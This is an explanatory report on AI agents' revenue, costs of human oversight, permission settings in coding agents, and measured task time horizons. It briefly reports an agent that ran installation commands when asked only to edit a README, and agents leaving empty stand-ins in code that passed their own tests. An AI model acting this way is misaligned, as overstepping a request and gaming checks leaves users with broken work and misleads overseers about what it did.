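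Microsoft's revenue figures are too broad to show how much it earns from agents. In spring 2026 it put the annual run rate of its whole AI business, which covers far more than agents, at more than $37 billion. In October it began to report a division called Agents and Infra, which had revenue of $76.8 billion in one quarter. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* lists the Azure cloud, Microsoft 365 subscriptions and traditional software licences among the division's products, so renewing the licence for an old server also adds to its revenue.

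To measure the benefit, Britain's tax authority ran a trial that gave Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, who estimated that they saved about an hour a week on average. If that is right, a $30 licence is very good value. But only 45% of them answered the survey, people who liked the software may have been more willing to reply, and the trial did not measure the time saved directly. It also tested Copilot as an assistant for individual employees, so it doesn't show whether an agent like Autopilot would save enough time to justify several times the price.

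Microsoft has a tool in preview that estimates how long a task would take a person and how much of it Copilot did. A finance chief can compare this estimate with the cost of the credits. Because Microsoft also sells the credits, a customer has good reason to time a few of the tasks itself.

### What Agentforce's recurring revenue includes

Salesforce launched Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, in 2024. Many companies keep their sales and customer-service records in Salesforce's software, so the agents have ready access to the data they need. By May 2025, Salesforce had closed more than 8,000 Agentforce deals, but only half were paid.

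Its main figure since then has been annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating charges in force at a given time. The first two figures below come from Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, and the rest come from Salesforce's quarterly releases.

| Quarter ending | Agentforce annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $540 million |
| January 2026 | $800 million |
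| April 2026 | $1.2 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion, on a wider definition |
| October 2026 | No figure among the release's highlights |

In the July quarter, Salesforce expanded Agentforce's recurring revenue figure to include its other AI products, the Slackbot assistant in its chat program Slack, and Headless 360, which lets outside AI tools use Salesforce's software. Even with these additions, the figure grew by only about 25%, compared with about 50% in each of the two previous quarters. Agentforce as previously defined must have grown more slowly than that, unless the additions earned nothing. Salesforce's release reported the increase over a full year, which was more than 240% and hides the slowdown.

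Salesforce left the figure out of its highlights in December, when it published its results for the October quarter. It had just bought other agent companies, and a total that included them would have been hard to compare with the old one, but companies also tend to leave out disappointing numbers. On the call with investors, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, instead said that bookings of AI products had risen 180% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, a summary written by software. Bookings are new orders, so the increase shows growing demand but not how much the products earn.

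In May Salesforce (2026) announced $1.2 billion of annual recurring revenue for Agentforce. That is about 3% of the roughly $46 billion in revenue the company expects this financial year. Two larger figures also carry the Agentforce name but include other products. The nearly $3.4 billion of recurring revenue announced for "Agentforce and Data 360" includes $1.1 billion from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce had bought. Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q1, ups outlook* puts revenue in a category called "Agentforce apps" at $6.91 billion for a single quarter. That is more than five times Agentforce's annual figure, so that category must consist mostly of Salesforce's ordinary sales and service software.

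Salesforce also counts "agentic work units", its own measure of what the agents do. It reported a cumulative 7.0 billion up to July and 7.2 billion in the following quarter, which add up to 14.2 billion, but its December release gives the total as 15.2 billion. The extra billion is probably past work by Fin and Qualified, two agent products that Salesforce had acquired and was now including. The quarterly figure includes them too, so the apparent doubling from 3.2 billion units in the July quarter is partly due to these acquisitions.

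Customers pay for Agentforce in two ways. Some editions of Salesforce's software include a limited amount of work by personal agents, which act for one employee, and customers who need more can upgrade to a more expensive edition. For agents that serve the whole organisation, such as one that handles refunds, Salesforce charges for the work done in units called Flex Credits. Customers used nearly 150% more of these credits in the October quarter than in the previous one. This is better evidence of use than a count of licences, but MarketBeat gives no starting figure, so the increase could be from a low base.

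The companies that install Salesforce's software for customers had benefited less from the boom. ChannelNews' *Salesforce accélère avec Agentforce mais les partenaires attendent encore les retombées* describes a survey of these partners in the United States, Europe and Asia by the investment bank TD Cowen. A third had noticed a strong rise in interest, with trials and first purchases, and 56% expected business to pick up once projects had matured. None yet considered Agentforce a driver of orders. This could be consistent with Salesforce's figures, because more than half of its Agentforce and Data 360 bookings in the April quarter came from existing customers, and a company that adds agents to software it already has may not need outside help. Customers may also have bought agents faster than they put them to use.

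By May 2025, Agentforce had handled more than 750,000 requests on Salesforce's own help site, but the number of customer service cases had fallen by only 7% from a year earlier. Many customers would probably have found their answers by searching the help pages anyway, so the agent replaced searches more often than it replaced employees' work.

By December 2026 Salesforce was using Fin on the site, its showcase for Agentforce. It had bought Fin's maker for $3.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Salesforce trotz Rekordquartal mit enttäuschendem Ausblick*. Salesforce told investors that Fin went live in 16 days and now handles all the site's traffic. MarketBeat's summary does not include how many of those conversations Fin passes on to staff, which another company would need to know to estimate its own savings.

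### What buyers report

The vendors' counts do not measure how widely each customer uses agents. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by ITPro, 79% of 300 senior executives said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% said they had fully adopted them in almost all workflows. A company could count as adopting agents whether it had one agent handling refunds or had rebuilt every department around them. Both shares may well have risen since the survey.

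Wide use would not guarantee a quick profit either. A company has to connect its data, write the rules and retrain staff before it saves anything, so even with 50 million registered agents and 15 billion work units, most customers might not yet have earned back what they spent.

### The cost of supervision

Human review is one reason savings can fall short. McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent at a bank, and tokens only 20 to 25%, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The article is an opinion piece by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, who uses the figures to argue that banks should apply human approval more selectively. He adds that the shares will vary by type of work. They also exclude fixed costs, such as building the agent.

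An example gives the same proportions. Suppose the tokens for an average case cost 30 cents, an employee reviews one case in five, and each review takes $4.50 of the employee's time. Review then averages 90 cents per case, or 75% of the $1.20 total.

Halving the vendor's token price would cut the cost per case to $1.05, a saving of 12.5%, while halving the number of reviews instead would cut it to 75 cents, a saving of 37.5%. A bank might therefore care less than a software team about a cheaper model. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cuts the cost of a task by 40%. If that held for the bank's work, it would reduce the bank's variable costs by only 8 to 10%. A more accurate model could be worth much more, even at a higher price per token, if the bank trusted it enough to review fewer cases.

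An agent can save money even when oversight accounts for most of its cost. If an employee handling every case alone would cost $4.50 per case, the agent in this example saves nearly three-quarters of that. Oversight makes up most of the bill partly because the model is so cheap. But the saving disappears quickly as reviews become more frequent. If the employee must check every case, and checking takes as long as doing the work, the total rises to $4.80 per case and the bank would be better off without the agent.

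Companies therefore have a strong incentive to remove checkpoints, and need to know which ones they can do without. Pan suggests judging this by the effect on the customer, the amount at stake, how easily the bank can reverse the action and how uncertain the case is. By these criteria, a person should decide on suspected fraud, loan rejections and large transfers to new recipients, while an agent could assemble documents or update internal records alone. Singapore's financial regulator likewise asks banks to match their controls to the risk.

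A checkpoint can also be expensive and catch nothing, because office staff are as prone to confirmation fatigue as programmers. Donna Wilczek, of the invoicing company Basware, told ITPro that employees given a long queue of approvals and little explanation will click through them, then take the blame for decisions the agent effectively made. By Hvizdalova's test, a company whose staff approve 99% of what the AI proposes probably has a rubber stamp. Claude Code users came close to that rate, approving 97% of permission prompts.

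The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything from an agent that is nearly always right. A company could test this by adding known mistakes to the queue, such as a refund to the wrong card, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The checkpoint works if they catch most of them, even if it rarely changes anything. A company whose reviewers miss most of them is getting little protection and has to give them fewer cases and more time for each, or find another kind of check. Some checkpoints have to stay whatever the result, as Pan acknowledges, because auditors require a person who can answer for the decision.

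## How much autonomy customers granted

A developer using a coding agent can turn off its permission prompts for a single afternoon, whereas a company that builds a refund agent sets the checkpoints once, for all the cases the agent handles. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how often its customers turned off the prompts, how long the agents then ran, and how often people stepped in.

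The researchers used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Anthropic's models. They could follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end and see each interruption, but almost all the work was software engineering. The API serves thousands of customers in many fields, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so the researchers judged 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls individually instead of following whole jobs.

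### Fewer prompts and more interruptions

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. With full auto-approve, Claude Code never waited for the user before acting, which puts these sessions at or near level 5 on the autonomy scale. The default was still level 2, so these users had chosen the higher level.

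Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building gradually, but says some users may just have taken a while to change their settings. Selection could also explain part of it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and some whose agent broke something early on will have stopped using it.

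More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. In this study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a bug fix with several tool calls counts as one turn.

These two trends are consistent, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The increase in interruptions is modest, as The Decoder pointed out, and experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

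Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support the idea that they were actively supervising. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, includes a clear case of supervision. A user asked the agent to edit a README file, the page that introduces a project, but it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the same request word for word.

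Claude Code also stopped by itself. On complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to request approval before acting. Such questions can prevent mistakes, but they depend on the model's judgment rather than a permission rule, so users can't count on one before a risky step.

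### How long the agent worked

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the very longest turns became longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users, and people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks, may have lowered the figure.

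Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and slow tests lengthen a turn without giving the agent more freedom. Still, the median helps correct the auto-approve figures. A session with every approval prompt turned off is formally at level 5, but if the agent answers after 45 seconds, a person can look at the work about once a minute. The agent has far more freedom in a 45-minute turn. One such turn lasts as long as 60 median ones, so long turns make up a larger share of the agent's working time than of its turns.

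### Tool calls on Anthropic's API

On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

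Claude made all these classifications by reading each tool call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, and judging whether a person was involved. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not check the results against customers' data, so they tested the method on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages has human writing in its conversation even though nobody is directing it.

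The 73% figure therefore probably overstates visible human involvement. But Anthropic also could not see what customers did with the output. If an agent drafts replies and an employee later checks them in the customer's own software, the agent may look unsupervised on the API. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the customers' companies can tell which is larger.

The figure is also hard to place on the autonomy scale. "In the loop" could mean that a person approved every action (level 2) or gave an instruction and read the result (level 3). The 20% of calls with no visible safeguard look most like level 5.

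Anthropic also scored the calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Restaurant reservations got 3 to 4 for autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading got 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Many of the riskiest actions were probably security tests.

Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but the share of jobs that include one could be much higher, because the sample counts tool calls rather than jobs. A coding agent that edits files 200 times adds 200 calls, nearly all of them reversible. A customer-service agent that looks up an order, checks a policy and emails the customer adds three, and the email cannot be taken back.

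People were less involved in complex work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more autonomy anyway.

### What the settings showed in June 2026

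In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code users had configured the product by June.

| Share | What it counts | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 5 |
| 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 5 in bypass mode, otherwise 2 with fewer prompts |
| 49.5% | Active terminal users who had written their own rule allowing shell commands | Nominally 2, but close to 5 for most of them |

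The rules in the last row were mostly very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. Python will run whatever the model writes, including a program that deletes a folder or uploads a file of passwords, so nearly all the users who had written a rule had let the agent do almost anything in the terminal without asking. They could still have been in Manual mode, and an administrator who looked only at the mode would then have put them at level 2. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

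The 62% figure is weaker because it includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command. The 25% figure is more informative because it counts sessions, but it excludes those in auto mode. Some customers were already using that mode, so the total share of sessions without permission prompts was higher. None of these numbers measures how many people used bypass mode in an isolated environment, as Anthropic advises.

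The February and June figures also shouldn't be combined into a trend. The February study recorded how often users at each level of experience worked without manual approval, while the June figure covers the mode in which sessions started, across all users.

Many users probably removed the prompts because they found them tedious and approved nearly all of them. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. That account comes from Anthropic's promotion of auto mode, but it is consistent with so many users writing such broad rules. Users who carefully decided which commands to trust would probably not have started by allowing all Python commands.

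### Agents that companies build

Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers have been more restrictive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, and focuses on 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot. Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% took at most ten (elsewhere in the paper given as fewer than ten) and 47% took fewer than five. With only 60 systems, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

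In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the builders had also fixed the order of the main steps. One agent that prepares insurance approval requests for doctors always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. By the definition in Anthropic's engineering guide, this is closer to a workflow than to an agent.

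Most of these systems belong at levels 1 to 3. One agent diagnoses technical failures and recommends a fix for an engineer to carry out, so it is at level 1. An agent that takes eight steps and then waits for an expert to check the result is at level 3. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests, which is closer to level 4.

Pan and colleagues found that teams limited how many steps their agents could take, gave them read-only access, or left the final decision to experts, mainly because they could not otherwise ensure consistent results.

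The sample overrepresents the researchers' professional contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how builders approach the problem rather than as fixed rates. The data are from April to November 2025, so some of the gap between these systems and Claude Code in June 2026 may reflect better models, not different customers.

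The nature of the work explains much of the remaining difference in autonomy. A developer can run tests to find out within minutes whether the agent's code works, while the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. A developer who uses bypass mode also mostly risks their own project, whereas a company that removes a checkpoint from a customer-service agent puts thousands of people at risk without their having a say. Some of those people may also be trying to trick the agent.

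A company can therefore be cautious with one agent and permissive with another. Garner Health, for example, made Claude Code's auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. That mode is level 4, well above most of the systems in the survey.

The gap is also smaller in practice than the settings suggest. The bug fix in Anthropic's documentation takes five tool calls, and a typical 45-second turn in Claude Code can't include many more. Most Claude Code turns would probably fit within the ten-step limit too. But the company's agent has to stop after ten steps, while Claude Code may continue for an hour if the job requires it.

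### How developers check the work

Permission prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found them overseeing agents in at least four ways: setting limits before the agent started, planning the job with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A developer in bypass mode may still do all of this, so a session at level 5 isn't necessarily unsupervised.

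The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves a lot of time but gives the agent's own tests too much weight. A developer who relies on one signal of success can miss shortcuts like the empty stand-ins on the Bun port. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, because people elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

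In a survey of 21 software engineers, Shukla, Feng and Wang (*Hedwig*, 2026) found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The milestone approach is closest to level 3. The most common worry, mentioned by 13 engineers, was subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code. Neither problem would show up in a permission prompt about a single command. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the job to confirming everything at the end.

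Written instructions may not be enough to make an agent stop when a developer wants it to. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's past approvals when to stop for approval. They tested it against Claude Code with an imaginary cautious developer, on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. A model used as a judge classified four of the changes as needing this developer's approval. Hedwig stopped for all four, and twice more unnecessarily. Claude Code had the same preferences in its instruction file but stopped for only two of the four. With a permissive developer who wanted no check-ins, Claude Code never stopped and Hedwig stopped four times.

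People promoting their own tool ran this very small test, and they used invented developers. It still illustrates why Anthropic recommends enforced rules when a user needs a guarantee.

### Codex and Cursor

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study led by OpenAI staff, used a model to estimate how long each of a sample of requests to OpenAI's Codex would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with individual accounts made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The estimate is based on the text of the request, so it measures how much work people asked for, not whether the agent completed it. A person could also give an agent a day's work and still approve every command.

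Running several agents at once is better evidence of autonomy, since a person running five agents can hardly answer prompts from all of them. Among users with company accounts, 67.4% never ran two agents at the same time during a week in June. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The top 1% of staff had at least 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Nobody can approve every step of that much work, so these users must be at level 3 or above much of the time.

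Cursor reports a similar divide between its heaviest users and the rest. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, and people merged 67% of those pull requests. Over four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and people merged 59% of them.

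Multiplying these rates shows that a single instruction led to merged code about 22% of the time, and a long conversation at least 47% of the time. Human direction may therefore still have been worth the effort, even with agents designed to work alone. But people probably keep talking to an agent that is making progress and abandon one that isn't, and a bigger job may need more turns for reasons unrelated to supervision.

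Cursor's agents can run commands freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when they need to leave it, usually to reach the internet. They operate at level 5 inside the sandbox and at level 2 when they need to leave it. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reported that about a third of requests on supported systems ran this way, and that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often. The other two-thirds could include requests from developers who approved every command and from developers who let every command run without prior approval.

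The figures for auto-approve rates, bypass sessions and allow rules all come from Anthropic and shouldn't be applied to other products. Codex and Cursor users start from different defaults, and a developer whose sandbox already removes most prompts has less reason to turn off the rest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the June figures, because they supported its case for making auto mode the default.

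In a pilot described by Anthropic, outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They saw only categories and percentages that Claude had produced. Anthropic warns that badly worded questions can yield misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. This happened with some of the teams' questions, so Anthropic gave them guidance on interpreting the results. The Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that more than half involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. That finding is compatible with only 0.8% of tool calls being irreversible, because advice on a legal dispute is consequential even if Claude takes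 no action. None of the three projects examined permission settings, so the figures on those still rest on Anthropic's own analysis.

### Are customers too cautious?

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "deployment overhang": models could handle more autonomy than customers gave them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar view. All three companies earn more when customers delegate more, but they also have better data than anyone else.

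Anthropic's first piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when it released new models. The researchers reasoned that if capability alone determined how long an agent could work, each release should have caused a jump. But customers take time to adopt a new model and trust it with bigger jobs, and the published chart averages over seven days, so better models could also have caused a gradual rise.

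The second piece of evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less supervision did not prevent better results. However, Anthropic's models also improved during those months, so employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct. In that case, they were giving the models about as much autonomy as the models could handle. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of whether a task had succeeded.

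Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that this figure can't be compared directly with the length of a turn, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs. If half the attempts fail, a customer who hands over such a task has to check the result carefully.

The Codex study perhaps offers better support for an overhang. OpenAI's employees delegate far more than its customers do, even though both can use the same product, so the model can't be what limits customers. Johnston and colleagues suggest that customers may lack the necessary skills, access to the right files, or a good process for reviewing the work. But OpenAI's employees also have no usage limits, and the study does not show that the additional work was worth what it would cost a paying customer.

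The companies in Pan and colleagues' study seem justified in being cautious. A model might be able to handle an insurance request alone, but a team that may not learn of a mistake for weeks can't quickly confirm that it does so reliably. Giving the model more autonomy would be risky until the team had a better way to check the results, which a stronger model would not provide by itself.

Individual developers' choices are harder to defend as careful judgments of risk. On the API, human involvement was lower on complex tasks than on simple ones, where mistakes are usually easier to spot. Nearly half of Claude Code's terminal users had let it run almost any command, many of them probably to avoid being asked again. The same developer might therefore be too permissive in the terminal, for example by letting an agent run any Python program, and too cautious in assigning work, never giving it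 a job of more than a few minutes.

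## Why agents fail more often on longer tasks

One reason to keep an agent's jobs short is that each extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the job. The agent then completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. If it gets 99% of steps right, it finishes a ten-step job about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step job 90% of the time, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

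The formula is too pessimistic for most real jobs, since agents notice some of their own mistakes and many mistakes do no lasting harm. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another. But the formula still makes it possible to estimate how much a check is worth.

### What a check is worth

The 100-step job can be split into ten blocks of ten steps, with a check after each block. The agent completes a block on the first try 90.4% of the time. If the check catches every failure and the agent may retry a failed block once, 0.9% of blocks fail twice, so the agent completes all ten blocks about 91% of the time. The table compares this with weaker arrangements for the same agent.

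| Arrangement | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| A check after every ten steps that catches half of the failures, one retry per block | 58% |
| A check at the end that catches every failure, one retry of the whole job | 60% |
| A check after every ten steps that catches every failure, one retry per block | 91% |

Checking early also requires fewer extra steps. The retries in the last row add about ten to the average job, while retrying the whole job adds about 63.

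The 91% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the check catches every failed block and never rejects a good one. It also assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which it won't if the agent failed because it misunderstood the task. Finally, it assumes that the failed attempt leaves nothing behind that spoils the next one.

Coding comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because tests catch many failures and version control can undo a failed attempt. In office work, an agent might misread a contract while preparing a report for a client. No test would catch the mistake, and the agent would base the next eight blocks on it.

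Some early evidence supports this distinction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found from records of failed runs that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes, but still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. The models studied were much weaker than those of late 2026, but client reports are still just as hard to test.

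### Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count consistently, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

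In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the step formula again, with minutes in place of steps, and T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

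The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32T. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close for such noisy data.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit Ord's formula. On METR's original task suite it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model failed on short tasks more often than the formula predicts for a model with such a long 50% horizon.

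### Why the formula missed

Agents may fail less often per minute as a task goes on because those that get through the early stages have understood what to do. Hamilton (2026) tested this by adding a parameter, *k*, to the constant-rate formula, giving S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the rate falls and dropped the assumption that it is constant.

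Even a falling rate doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5. With *k* at 0.6, its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes, but it was 27, which implies a *k* of about 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord therefore expected Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Opus 4.5 to be unusually low, but it was similar to those for other agents, and he wrote that this puzzled him.

The failure rate may also only appear to fall. This would happen if an agent's failure rate per minute were constant within each task but higher on some tasks than others. The long tasks it completed would mostly be those with low failure rates, so it would look more reliable on long tasks than a single failure rate would predict. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate really falls during a task or only appears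 to.

METR reports that in repeated runs on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So tasks that take people about the same time clearly do differ in difficulty. Zhao used repeated runs to separate this effect from a failure rate that falls during a task, and found no clear evidence of such a fall in any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the data suggested that the failure rate rises. But this relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and results on the newer suite depended on whether METR had timed people or estimated how long they would take.

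Some of the gap is probably measurement error. METR (2026) explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten its fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. A METR researcher demonstrated this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its method that had made every curve too flat, including the one behind the Opus 4.5 figures.

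The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly.

The gap is therefore good evidence that failure rates differ between tasks, but weak evidence that agents get more reliable as they work. These differences limit how much retries help. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance at each of those tasks, retrying once after each failure would raise its success rate to 75%, assuming a perfect check for failures. But a retry can't help with the third of the tasks that it always fails. If it has even odds on each of the tasks where its results vary, one retry raises its success rate only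 to about 58%.

The gap between the formulas grows large for a buyer who needs 99% reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while Hamilton's with *k* at 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

### Horizons in 2026

The highest 50% horizon METR had measured by 20 March 2026 was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's margins of error often extend to half or double the estimate. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few tasks on which the model did very well account for most of the drop.

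When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its current task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has too few failures to tell where the model's success rate drops to 50%. A better model's measurement could then be much higher because of a few tasks, or because METR overestimated how long those tasks take people.

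In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer but did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

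Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models had trouble reading the screen. Computer use has improved since, but in June 2026 the best agent fully completed only about a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

### Success on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and nobody steps in to help the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work by the company's own researchers, where people do step in. It reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

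Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, since a researcher may step in just to add a preference. But OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. The researcher acts as the check between blocks in the 100-step example. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed a lot of the work that is hardest to check.

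In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents can handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He also reports that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. This is a fair objection to using the task lengths agents manage on benchmarks to forecast what they will do at work. But the two measures could also diverge because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may give better agents vaguer or harder ones.

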